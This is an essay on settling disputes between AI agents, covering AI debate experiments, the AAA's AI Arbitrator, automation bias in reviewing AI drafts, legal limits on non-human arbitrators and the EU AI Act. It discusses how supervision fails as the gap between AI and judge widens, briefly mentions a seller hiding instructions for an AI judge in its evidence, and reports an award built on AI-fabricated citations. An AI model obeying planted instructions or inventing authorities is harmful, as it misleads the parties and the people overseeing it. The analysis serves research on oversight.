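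Sampling doesn't help a judge who lacks expertise. A calculation of how much snow a roof can bear may fit on one page, but someone who isn't an engineer could read all of it and still not know whether it is right. Persuasion can mislead even a judge who has read everything and knows the field, because each agent can produce a fluent answer to every point the other makes. In the bargaining experiments, the stronger model got the better price, and a stronger model might also win hearings that its principal should lose.

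### Two AIs and a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. If the seller's agent says most of the flagged rows are separate branches of one firm, the buyer's agent can reply with ten pairs of rows that share both a street address and a phone number. The judge then needs to look at only 20 rows.

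*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the most encouraging result with human judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The debaters had the story and could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

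Later experiments removed some of these advantages. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each wrote down an answer, then spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). The abstract reports a larger improvement of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but this compares debate with the single adviser. Compared with their own earlier answers, those people gained 6.9 points from debate.

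In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words a turn.

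| Experiment | Without or before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, a hidden story | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, panels voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain for single judges in the newest experiment is less impressive than it looks. The judges began below 50%, so they would have improved on average by tossing a coin for their second answer, and they finished less than eight points above chance. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues had a group that answered twice without AI help, which would have shown how much people improve by thinking again. The single adviser is the best available comparison, and it produced no gain in either experiment.

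Panels did best when members voted separately and more confident votes carried more weight. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a useful signal for single judges. Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. A marketplace could accept rulings made with that much confidence and send the rest to a panel. It would have to test the cut-off on its own cases, because the people in the COVID-19 study were overconfident, especially when they felt most certain.

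### Where debate stops helping

Khan's debaters had the story, which the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues report that earlier experiments without such an advantage found no consistent benefit from debate over having judges answer directly, and that in one recent study debate helped only when the debaters could identify right answers better than the judge could. Two agents disputing what happened have this advantage because they hold the full record of the job. Neither has it when they dispute what "deduplicated" means. They can tell the judge how other buyers use the word, but no text hidden from the judge contains the answer.

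Debate also becomes less reliable as the AIs improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues comparing four methods of supervision. Debate did best at any given gap in skill between the supervisor and the AI, but every method failed more often as the gap grew. Replacing the human judge with a small AI model is not a reliable solution. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%.

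All these experiments pitted equally capable debaters against each other, but a large seller may bring a much better agent than its customer. A marketplace could correct for this by having two copies of one model argue the case from the evidence that both sides filed. That would cost a few cents, and a word limit would keep the transcript short enough for a person to read.

### Experts, repeat runs and the burden of proof

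Courts have long had to decide cases that the judge doesn't fully understand. A court can appoint its own expert, who answers to the judge, because experts hired by the parties tend to support whoever pays them. For the snow load, an engineer would redo the calculation and report the result. For the supplier records, an hour of a data analyst's time would cost more than the file, so a duplicate-finding program that the marketplace had published beforehand could replace the expert.

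A judge has to ask the expert a narrow question, such as "How many of these rows describe the same company?" Whether the seller did the job is for the judge to decide. A judge who asks the expert that broader question and can't check the reply has in effect let the expert decide the case.

A judge can also give the same brief to three other agents and compare the results, which is far more practical than asking a second builder to put up the same house. If their files contain 0.5%, 0.8% and 1% near-duplicates, the judge knows roughly what a buyer in this market can expect from a "deduplicated" file, and 6% looks poor. Few other methods let a judge measure what a disputed word means in practice. But three files at 40 dollars each cost more than the dispute is worth, so a marketplace would do better to run the comparison once and use it in every similar case. It should also use different models,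 since one model may read the brief the same way each time. If the work depends on changing facts, such as current prices, a later run can't show what the seller should have found at the time.

An agent's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, because the explanation may not describe what led to the action, and the party the agent represents benefits if the judge believes it.

The two sides can also agree in advance on how to check work that is too large to read. For example, they might write in the brief that an independent caller will try 100 phone numbers, drawn at random after delivery, and that the buyer gets a refund if more than three are wrong. A file with 1% wrong numbers would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one with 10% wrong numbers would pass less than 1% of the time. The result is less certain for files in between, but both sides can work out the odds before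 they agree on a price. The seller can't prepare for the test by cleaning only some of the rows, because nobody knows which ones the caller will try.

When none of this settles the facts, the judge can use the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the judge can't tell who is right. In most civil cases, the party making a claim has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A judge can therefore reach a decision without understanding everything. If the buyer says half the phone numbers are wrong but offers only its agent's word, the buyer loses.

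The burden of proof can also discourage agents from overwhelming the judge with documents. A party that must prove something should have to identify the log entries that prove it, so that filing 3,000 pages of logs doesn't help its case. Sometimes only one side has the evidence. For example, only the seller knows whether its agent ever ran a duplicate check, so a sensible rule would require the seller to produce the log and let the judge assume the check was never run if it can't. This would also give sellers a reason to keep logs.

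Both sides agree on the facts, so the burden of proof doesn't determine what "deduplicated" means. Many legal systems have a separate rule of last resort for unclear wording, under which the judge prefers the reading less favourable to whoever wrote it. The buyer's agent wrote the brief, so under this rule the seller would keep the 40 dollars. The rule is blunt, but a person can apply it in a minute, and it gives buyers a reason to write clearer briefs.

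### The AI Arbitrator

An AI can do most of the judging and leave a person to check it, rather than helping the person to judge. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which opened on 3 November 2025, works this way. It began with two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable, as Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) explains. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

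Both sides must agree to AI-led arbitration. They file their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Each party can then correct the summary of its own case, which addresses a common complaint that the arbitrator never understood the argument. The AI lists the key issues, which a human arbitrator can edit, and then analyses them. The arbitrator can comment on the analysis before the AI drafts an award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft before signing it.

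The American Arbitration Association's descriptions of who decides don't quite match. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", and the AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object to the choice. The product's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, presents the AI as a tool for summary and analysis that makes no decisions of its own. Either description would allow a careful arbitrator to consider the case afresh, or a less careful one to read the AI's draft and sign it.

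In May 2026, National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* gave the limit as 25,000 dollars per claim. A&O Shearman's *AI as arbitrator for certain low-value construction disputes at AAA-ICDR* had earlier called that figure only a possible limit. The rules of February 2026 contain no limit. The association has since opened the service to commercial disputes, and its web page doesn't mention a limit for those either.

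The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI Arbitrator saves 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published in October 2025, before the launch, gave similar figures and attributed them to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The advertised savings therefore began as estimates from tests, and the association has not published a count of finished cases that would show whether they are accurate.

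Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association has also projected a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a cut of 40% to 50%, about twice the advertised saving, and it depends on the parties filing early. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the stage in which the parties correct the summaries.

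Filing a claim costs $2,500, which is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and more than 60 times the price of the supplier records. The process could work for much smaller cases, because the AI's share costs little and agents could check the summaries within seconds. The human judge at the end is the expensive part, so it matters whether the judge improves the result.

### Reviewing a draft that is already written

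An arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft is in much the same position as the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who heard from a single adviser. Those judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and in about half of these the judge switched to the wrong answer.

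Reviewers like these would make a good AI's rulings worse. If its drafts were right 90% of the time, the final rulings would be right about 79% of the time, because the reviewers would spoil more drafts than they fixed. With these figures, review improves the result only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. Arbitrators know their field, and those who work with a reliable system would learn to trust it more, so they would spoil fewer good drafts. But that trust would probably also lead them to approve more bad ones.

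This tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong is called automation bias, and professionals have it too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Experience helped, but not enough to make the review safe. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82% of the scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced.

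A draft can also influence a reviewer who disagrees with it, through anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals sentenced an imaginary shoplifter after rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to total three or nine. Those who rolled nine gave sentences averaging almost eight months, compared with just over five months for those who rolled three. Similarly, if a draft awards a buyer a $20 refund, an arbitrator who finds that too generous may reduce it to $15, even if they would have awarded $2.40 after reading the file without the draft.

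None of these people was reviewing a draft award, and nobody has published such a test with arbitrators. The AI Arbitrator has some protection against both biases, because the human arbitrator edits the list of issues and comments on the analysis before any draft exists. But the AI writes the first version at every stage, and the rules never require an independent view from the arbitrator. The award is also due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, and the arbitrator has to deal with the issues, the analysis and the draft in that time. If the fee is the same for approving a draft as for rewriting it, the arbitrator earns more per hour by approving it.

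### How would anyone know?

The parties can't tell how much the arbitrator did. They never see the draft, so they can't compare it with the award, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later lawsuit. Their satisfaction isn't reliable evidence of the arbitrator's involvement either, since Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that even a brief human review makes a process seem fair.

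Two partners at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke predicted in Law360 (2025) that courts will ask whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A Canadian court has set aside one award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign of it, such as an invented citation.

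The association could answer part of the question from its own records. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* suggests it would be useful to know how often human review confirms or overturns the AI's decision. That figure would be helpful, but hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts were wrong. If arbitrators change the result in five drafts out of 100, the review is excellent if only those five were wrong, but poor if 20 were.

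A better test would be for the association to occasionally plant a wrong draft in an arbitrator's queue and stop it before it reached the parties. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto scans of real luggage, which also keeps the screeners alert. If arbitrators caught 60% of the planted errors and one real draft in ten was wrong, about 4% of final awards would still be wrong. The test needs a fair number of cases, because an arbitrator who catches 12 out of 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Results for a whole panel would therefore be more reliable than results for one person.

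To reduce the bias itself, the arbitrator could write a short provisional ruling before seeing any of the AI's analysis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with others that made people think before they saw the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people liked them less. In Rahman and colleagues' study, everyone wrote down an answer first, but a wrong adviser still talked half of the correct judges out of theirs. The provisional ruling would still record what the arbitrator thought before the AI had any influence, and the association could require a reason for every change of mind. The arbitrator would have to read the whole file to write it, which would use up some of the promised savings. For small disputes, a marketplace could ask for a provisional ruling in one case out of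 ten, chosen at random.

The debate experiments suggest that having the AI write two drafts, one for each side, would be an easier change. In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. The sceptics did about equally well with either, so the benefit may depend on who is judging. Alternatively, the parties could object to a single draft before the arbitrator signs it, as lawyers in some Californian courts do when a judge publishes a tentative ruling. Human parties might take another month to argue over the draft, but two agents could each file a 100-word objection in a few seconds. The arbitrator would then start with the strongest objection to the ruling instead of having to find it.

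Planted errors would show whether any of these changes worked, but only for mistakes that everyone would recognise, such as a sum that doesn't add up or an invoice that the draft overlooks. An arbitrator who catches all of those has read the file carefully, but may still be wrong about whether 600 near-duplicates were too many.

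## Does the law require a human arbitrator?

A marketplace that doubts whether human review improves an AI's drafts might prefer to leave the person out. Whether it legally can depends on what it needs the ruling for. If an escrow service holds the 40 dollars for the supplier records, it can pay the winner based on a model's ruling without going to court. But if the money was never in escrow, or the loser owes more than the escrow holds, somebody has to make the loser pay.

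An arbitral award is useful here because the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, obliges courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few listed objections applies. Suppose half the phone numbers in the file were wrong, and the buyer's staff wasted 5,000 dollars' worth of time calling them. The escrow can return 40 dollars at most. The buyer has to collect the rest from the seller's bank account, which may be on another continent. In *The New York Convention's Borderline*, Lehmann expects court enforcement to stay important because many parties can't or won't lock up enough money in advance.

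An award also protects a winner who already has the money. If the loser sues to get it back, courts generally won't rehear a dispute that an award has settled, even if the arbitrator got the law wrong. But if the ruling was only a step in a contract, the loser may be able to reargue the dispute over "deduplicated". An escrow therefore only postpones the question of the ruling's legal status. Hardly anyone will sue over a single 40-dollar ruling, but a company that has lost 2,000 of them might.

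### Does an award need a human author?

French law has the clearest rule. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, to serve as arbitrators. If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration. However, the article is one of the rules on domestic arbitration, and the code doesn't list it among those that also apply to international cases. Article 1023 of the Dutch arbitration statute also requires a human arbitrator.

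The New York Convention doesn't explicitly require an arbitrator to be human, as Federico Ast and Pietro Ortolani both note in *Are AI-Assisted Awards Enforceable Under the New York Convention?* (2026), a debate on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog. Ast, the founder of Kleros, argues that the treaty requires only a binding decision by a competent tribunal under a valid agreement, so an award's legitimacy comes from consent and proper procedure. Ortolani, a law professor, adds that some countries let companies act as arbitrators, which makes it hard to find an international principle that only humans can arbitrate.

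Ast's company would benefit from this reading, and Ortolani sees limits to it. Companies rarely act as arbitrators, and a company is at least a legal person, which an AI system is not. If two firms choose Amsterdam as the seat, or legal home, of their arbitration and let an AI model decide, a Dutch court could set the award aside, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it. The choice of seat may therefore matter more than the Convention's wording.

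Lehmann reads the Convention differently. He considers its references to appointing arbitrators and authenticating awards only superficial evidence that arbitrators must be human. He mainly argues that arbitration is a search for a just result, whereas a language model only predicts what human arbitrators would probably say. A coin toss can also settle a dispute, but nobody would call the result an award. Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator who took part in the Kluwer debate, similarly sees a valid argument that an award contains a human element, because people want to be ruled thoughtfully, not mechanically.

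Lehmann limits this conclusion to current models, so it might not hold for later ones. He also concedes that human arbitrators often give formal reasons that hide their real motives, which weakens the contrast with a model. His remaining objection is that no person has formed an opinion about the case. That matters a great deal if the treaty protects a particular way of deciding, but much less if it protects whatever procedure two companies have freely chosen.

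Even a court that accepts an AI's ruling as an award can refuse to enforce it. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* identifies three likely objections:

- A party had no chance to present its case. This could happen if the AI applied an industry standard for duplicates that neither side had mentioned.
- The procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, for example because they had banned AI drafting.
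- Enforcement would violate the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect.

The first problem is easy to prevent, because the AI can show both agents its reasoning and let them reply before it rules. Nappert thinks the parties can waive the first two objections in advance but not the third. Public policy varies by country. In April 2025, a working group of France's highest civil court concluded that adjudication must remain human-led, so a winner who needs to collect from the loser's assets in France has more reason to worry.

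### An American statute from 1925

The Federal Arbitration Act sets out when US courts confirm an arbitration award, which turns it into a court judgment. The Act doesn't define "arbitrator", but the lawyer Ted Folkman argues in *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, published on Letters Blogatory, that the word means a human being.

Folkman first shows that, under the Act, an award must come from an arbitrator. The title of its section on confirmation mentions the "award of arbitrators", and another section calls for a single arbitrator unless the agreement says otherwise. He then asks what "arbitrator" meant when Congress passed the Act, because the current Supreme Court reads statutes that way. A 1910 law dictionary and a 1913 general dictionary both define an arbitrator as a person. The Act also provides for arbitrators to sign summonses and for witnesses to appear before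 them. Above all, it lets courts cancel an award if the arbitrators were partial, corrupt or guilty of misconduct. A program can be biased, but Folkman thinks it makes no sense to call one corrupt.

He deliberately avoids arguing about whether machines can reason. He wanted a dull, technical argument that only Congress could overcome.

Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, reaches the same conclusion, though he and Folkman began by writing an article together, so their views are not fully independent. Evans focuses on the objection that arbitration rests on consent, so the parties should be able to choose any judge they like. He answers with *Hall Street*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties can't add by contract to the Act's grounds for overturning an award. He reasons that if they can't change those grounds, they can't redefine "arbitrator" either. A contract to obey an astrologer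 may bind the people who sign it, but no court would confirm the astrologer's answer as an award.

Evans also raises constitutional doubts, because court confirmation puts the power of the state behind the result. He cites a Wisconsin case that allowed an algorithm's risk score in criminal sentencing only because a judge still made the final decision. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since a defendant facing prison has rights that a buyer of data lacks.

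Evans summarises three other scholars, who disagree about what follows from the Act. Imre Szalai emphasises that the merchants behind the Act wanted quick, flexible ways to settle disputes, and an AI could provide one. Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal law that forbids AI arbitrators. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only persons, but concludes that this leaves each state free to permit AI arbitration under its own law.

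The dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody in 1913 had to choose between a human arbitrator and a machine. The word "person" may describe the only arbitrators there were without excluding others. The argument from human failings is also incomplete, because a court can cancel an award that a party obtained by "corruption, fraud, or undue means", which would cover a seller who hid instructions to the AI judge in its evidence. Still, the Supreme Court's current method favours Folkman and Evans. Folkman himself isn't confident of winning, because courts have sometimes stretched the parties' freedom of choice to support arbitration. A company that may need an American court should assume that the court could refuse to confirm a ruling by AI alone.

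### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

On 22 April 2026, a Montreal judge annulled an award because the human arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Apparently no court had annulled an award for that reason before. The Quebec Superior Court case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), concerned Osman, a care provider that had agreed in August 2019 to house adults for a public health authority. The first resident didn't arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted payment for the time in between, and its association, ARIHQ, estimated the amount at 1,225,000 Canadian dollars.

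The contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority confirmed its refusal to pay on 3 November 2021, but ARIHQ didn't send the notice until 1 August 2024. The parties had to pick an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing about the deadline, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, without deciding whether Osman deserved the money.

The award supported this result with invented authorities. It quoted a legal scholar's article that nobody could find. It cited three court decisions that didn't exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. It also cited an arbitration involving a hospital, but Quebec's legal information service confirmed that no such arbitration existed. A labour case with a similar reference number was real, but it concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, not one in a contract. The arbitrator's own reasoning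 relied on no other authorities, and any others in the award appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful, because Quebec gives people three years to bring such claims and doesn't let contracts shorten that period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court can't annul an award over a legal mistake, and the arbitrator may well have reached the right result, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

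Sheehan annulled the award anyway, because the parties hadn't received the procedure they had agreed to. They had chosen a particular person and were entitled to that person's decision. He explained that writing the reasons is part of deciding, since a judge often discovers only while writing that a first impression was wrong. An arbitrator also has to keep deliberations secret and may not hand the decision to someone else. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that AI was used, but Sheehan found the false references enough to conclude that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the outcome.

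Under the judgment, an arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues. Sheehan noted that lawyers already use AI to summarise documents, search large files, transcribe recordings and polish text, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable tool if people verify its output. But he said an arbitrator may not let a tool or another person take over the decision or the reasons for it. Not every false citation invalidates an award. A court has to consider how serious the lapse was and how far it affected the result, and in this case the invented authorities were central. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim again.

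The proof that the arbitrator delegated his decision to a model was indirect. The invented cases show that he didn't check his sources, but he could have decided the dispute himself and then asked a model to find support. If the model had supplied real cases, the award would have looked normal and probably survived.

The annulment may influence courts outside Quebec, because the rule Sheehan applied closely mirrors one in the New York Convention, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. But the rule protects the parties' choice of judge, and the parties could choose AI. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* infers that a party who had agreed to an AI arbitrator would find it very hard to get the result annulled. The court would still have to decide whether a ruling by AI alone was an award.

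### The European rules

The European Union regulates AI in dispute resolution but does not ban it. The high-risk category in its AI Act includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). Providers of high-risk systems must test them, document how they work, manage their risks and make human oversight possible.

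These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July postponed them (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). For stand-alone systems, which would include most AI judges, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers have until 2 August 2028.

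In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and won't be even in their final form. The law firm Aceris Law finds two conditions in the draft. A dispute resolution body must intend to use the system in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and the system must help that body with the facts or the law. Maxi Scherer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026) concludes from the draft that arbitration will usually meet the first condition and mediation usually won't, because a mediator can't bind the parties.

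For the supplier records, the draft would probably lead to these results if the ruling bound both sides:

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes the buyer's or seller's arguments | No |
| Transcribes a hearing or puts the evidence in date order | No |
| Counts the rows and reads the delivery time | Probably not, as a narrow procedural task |
| Checks a human judge's finished draft for overlooked evidence | No |
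| Suggests whether 6% near-duplicates breaches the contract | Yes |
| Drafts the ruling for a person to sign | Yes |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person at the end. But if the arbitrator decides first and the AI only checks for omissions afterwards, the AI probably falls outside the category.

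According to Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". That sentence is about AI that supports judges. A recital can also only guide how courts read a law, not create a separate ban. The Act therefore doesn't clearly prohibit AI arbitration between two consenting companies.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has an older rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Having a person sign off on an automated decision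 as a formality may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Article 22 protects only individuals. A dispute between two companies' agents therefore normally falls outside it, even if the supplier records contain people's names, because the ruling isn't about those people. The article may apply if the seller is a freelancer working under their own name. Marketplaces would therefore have to know whether each agent's principal is an individual or a company, and many agents' principals are unidentified.

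The AI Act has no such exception for companies. The Commission's draft expressly includes institutions that handle disputes between businesses. A dispute between companies' agents falls outside the high-risk rules if the result doesn't bind the parties, if the AI does only procedural work, or if the case has no connection with the EU. That connection is hard to define. The Act can apply to a judge outside the EU if someone uses the AI's output in the EU, and Scherer notes that the draft doesn't specify whether enforcing an award against property in the EU counts as such use.

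It is also unclear whether the rules cover an evaluator in an escrow. The draft describes dispute resolution as adjudicating a dispute with the help of an impartial body. An evaluator that the buyer picks and that checks a file before anyone complains arguably doesn't do this. An AI that decides between the two sides after the buyer objects fits the description much better, especially since the draft also mentions complaints boards.

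### Binding results without an award

A marketplace that wants an AI to decide can try to avoid needing an award by using expert determination, in which the parties ask an expert to answer a specific question and agree to be bound by the answer. Buyers and sellers of companies often use an accountant this way to settle the final price. An AI could similarly determine how many of the 10,000 rows describe the same supplier.

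An expert determination binds the parties as part of their contract, so the New York Convention doesn't help the winner collect. Lehmann mentions a 2022 proposal for a separate treaty on expert determination, which would be unnecessary if the Convention already covered it. Until such a treaty exists, a winner without an escrow has to sue for breach of contract. Expert determination is also poorly suited to judgment disputes, because a court may consider the meaning of "deduplicated" to be a legal question rather than a technical one like counting duplicates. A careless human expert can often be sued, but the company that supplies the AI will probably have excluded its liability.

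The parties can go further and make the AI's answer a condition of payment. For example, the buyer might owe 40 dollars if a named model, given the file and an agreed prompt, answers that the file meets the brief. Evans accepts that people can bind themselves to an AI process this way, though he denies that its output is an award. An escrow can then move the money without waiting for anyone to comply.

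Making payment depend on a model's answer gives the loser little protection. Nobody has to hear the seller before the model produces its answer, and a mistaken "no" leaves the seller unpaid for good work. The contract has to specify the model version and what happens if its answers vary between runs. If the supplier withdraws that version before delivery, the condition can never be met. The loser can still ask a court to find that the other side tampered with the input or that the term is unfair. Calling the answer a payment condition may not avoid the AI Act, since the Commission looks at what the system is for. These risks may be tolerable for a 40-dollar file, because neither side could afford to enforce an award anyway.

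A human can also sign the AI's ruling to make it look like an ordinary award. In the Mexican Kleros case, the court enforced an award in which a human arbitrator had adopted the jurors' decision. Lehmann calls this an evasion of the law, because an arbitrator who only certifies a result hasn't looked for a just one. If signing were enough, he argues, anything could become an award. Ast objects to the deception more than to the AI. Parties who paid for a named arbitrator's judgment and got only a signature did not get what they agreed to.

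Evans would ask whether the person reviewing an AI's draft had the time, evidence and expertise to assess it and was free to reject it. A person who checks only for obvious errors would fail this test. Evans thinks the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator passes it, and Folkman also thinks that approach is probably lawful. Neither conclusion covers an arbitrator who signs drafts without reading them, but Ortolani expects courts to demand strong grounds before refusing to enforce an award.

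Ortolani also considers an agreement that openly requires the arbitrator to sign whatever the AI decides, so nobody is deceived. He compares it to a consent award, in which an arbitrator records a settlement the parties have reached. But parties to a settlement know the terms they are agreeing to, whereas here the AI would not yet have written them.

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, an article in the Journal of International Arbitration, proposes dividing AI arbitration into two tracks. In the first, human arbitrators find the facts, do the legal reasoning, sign the award and disclose which AI tools they used. In the second, a certified AI system decides the case. The article recommends AI-only arbitration only in limited pilots, for highly structured, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, nobody could change the system during the pilot,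 and a human would check that the process was lawful and fair. A record of the software versions and each step would help a court examine the process without retrying the case.

Many disputes between agents fit that description. But a trial can't make its rulings enforceable in a country whose law requires a human arbitrator, so it would have to rely on escrow or on losers who pay voluntarily. The human check might also become a formality. The article acknowledges that the proposed records can reveal that someone altered a logged step, but not that the AI misread "deduplicated" or that the log left something out. Limiting the trial to disputes with fixed tests would reduce the risk of misreading, but the trial would then reveal little about how an AI handles a vague brief.

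Consent is harder to establish when agents make the contract. Evans thinks any American law allowing AI arbitration should require specific, informed consent, with more than a standard clause. Ast, who is much more favourable to AI judges, also insists that consent be genuine. A buyer's agent might accept the seller's terms in half a second, including a clause that lets a model decide disputes. The law would probably attribute that acceptance to the buyer, who may never have heard of the clause. Before any purchases, the buyer could sign a single instruction stating whether its agent may accept an AI judge, and up to what amount. The seller's agent would need to see that instruction before relying on the clause.

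## How many agent disputes can human judges handle?

If the law or a cautious principal insists on a human judge, somebody has to be free to hear the case. How many judges that takes depends on five numbers:

judges needed = transactions × dispute rate × share sent to a human × hours per ruling ÷ hours a judge works in a year

Suppose agents make a billion deals a year, the parties dispute 1% of them, each ruling takes one hour, and a judge spends 1,500 hours a year on rulings. The system would need about 6,670 full-time judges if people decided every dispute, or about 67 if they decided one in a hundred.

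Agents don't seem to trade on that scale yet. At the same rates, the 1.77 million jobs that Virtuals reports would produce 17,700 disputes, enough work for 12 people. The dispute rate could also be lower than 1%, since only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote. At that rate, a billion deals would need about 1,330 judges. But if 3% of deals end in a dispute, and agents file so much evidence that each ruling takes two hours, the estimate rises from 67 judges to 400. The share of disputes sent to a human is the easiest number to change, because a marketplace can cut it a hundredfold by rewriting a rule.

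The formula also assumes that cases arrive evenly. Sixty-seven judges can decide about 100,000 one-hour cases a year. If one company's agents filed 50,000 complaints overnight, the judges would need six months to decide them, even if nobody else filed any. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of agents can fail.

### Who could do the judging?

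The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has over 4,900 arbitrators and mediators, and parties filed 580,000 cases with it in 2025, according to its website. More than 511,000 of those cases came from a single programme for no-fault insurance claims in New York State, according to AAA's *2025 Annual Report*. Those claims are much alike and some settle before an arbitrator rules, so the total is weak evidence that a few thousand people can handle a huge caseload of other disputes. AAA's other cases numbered about 69,000. JAMS, another large American provider, reports receiving 21,939 new cases in 2025, and the International Chamber of Commerce registered 894, according to ICC (2026). Without the New York claims, the three providers' cases total about 92,000, less than 1% of the 10 million disputes in the example.

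Many arbitrators have other jobs. If each of the AAA's 4,900 panelists spent 200 spare hours a year on disputes between agents, they would do the work of about 650 full-time judges, a tenth of the number needed to hear every case.

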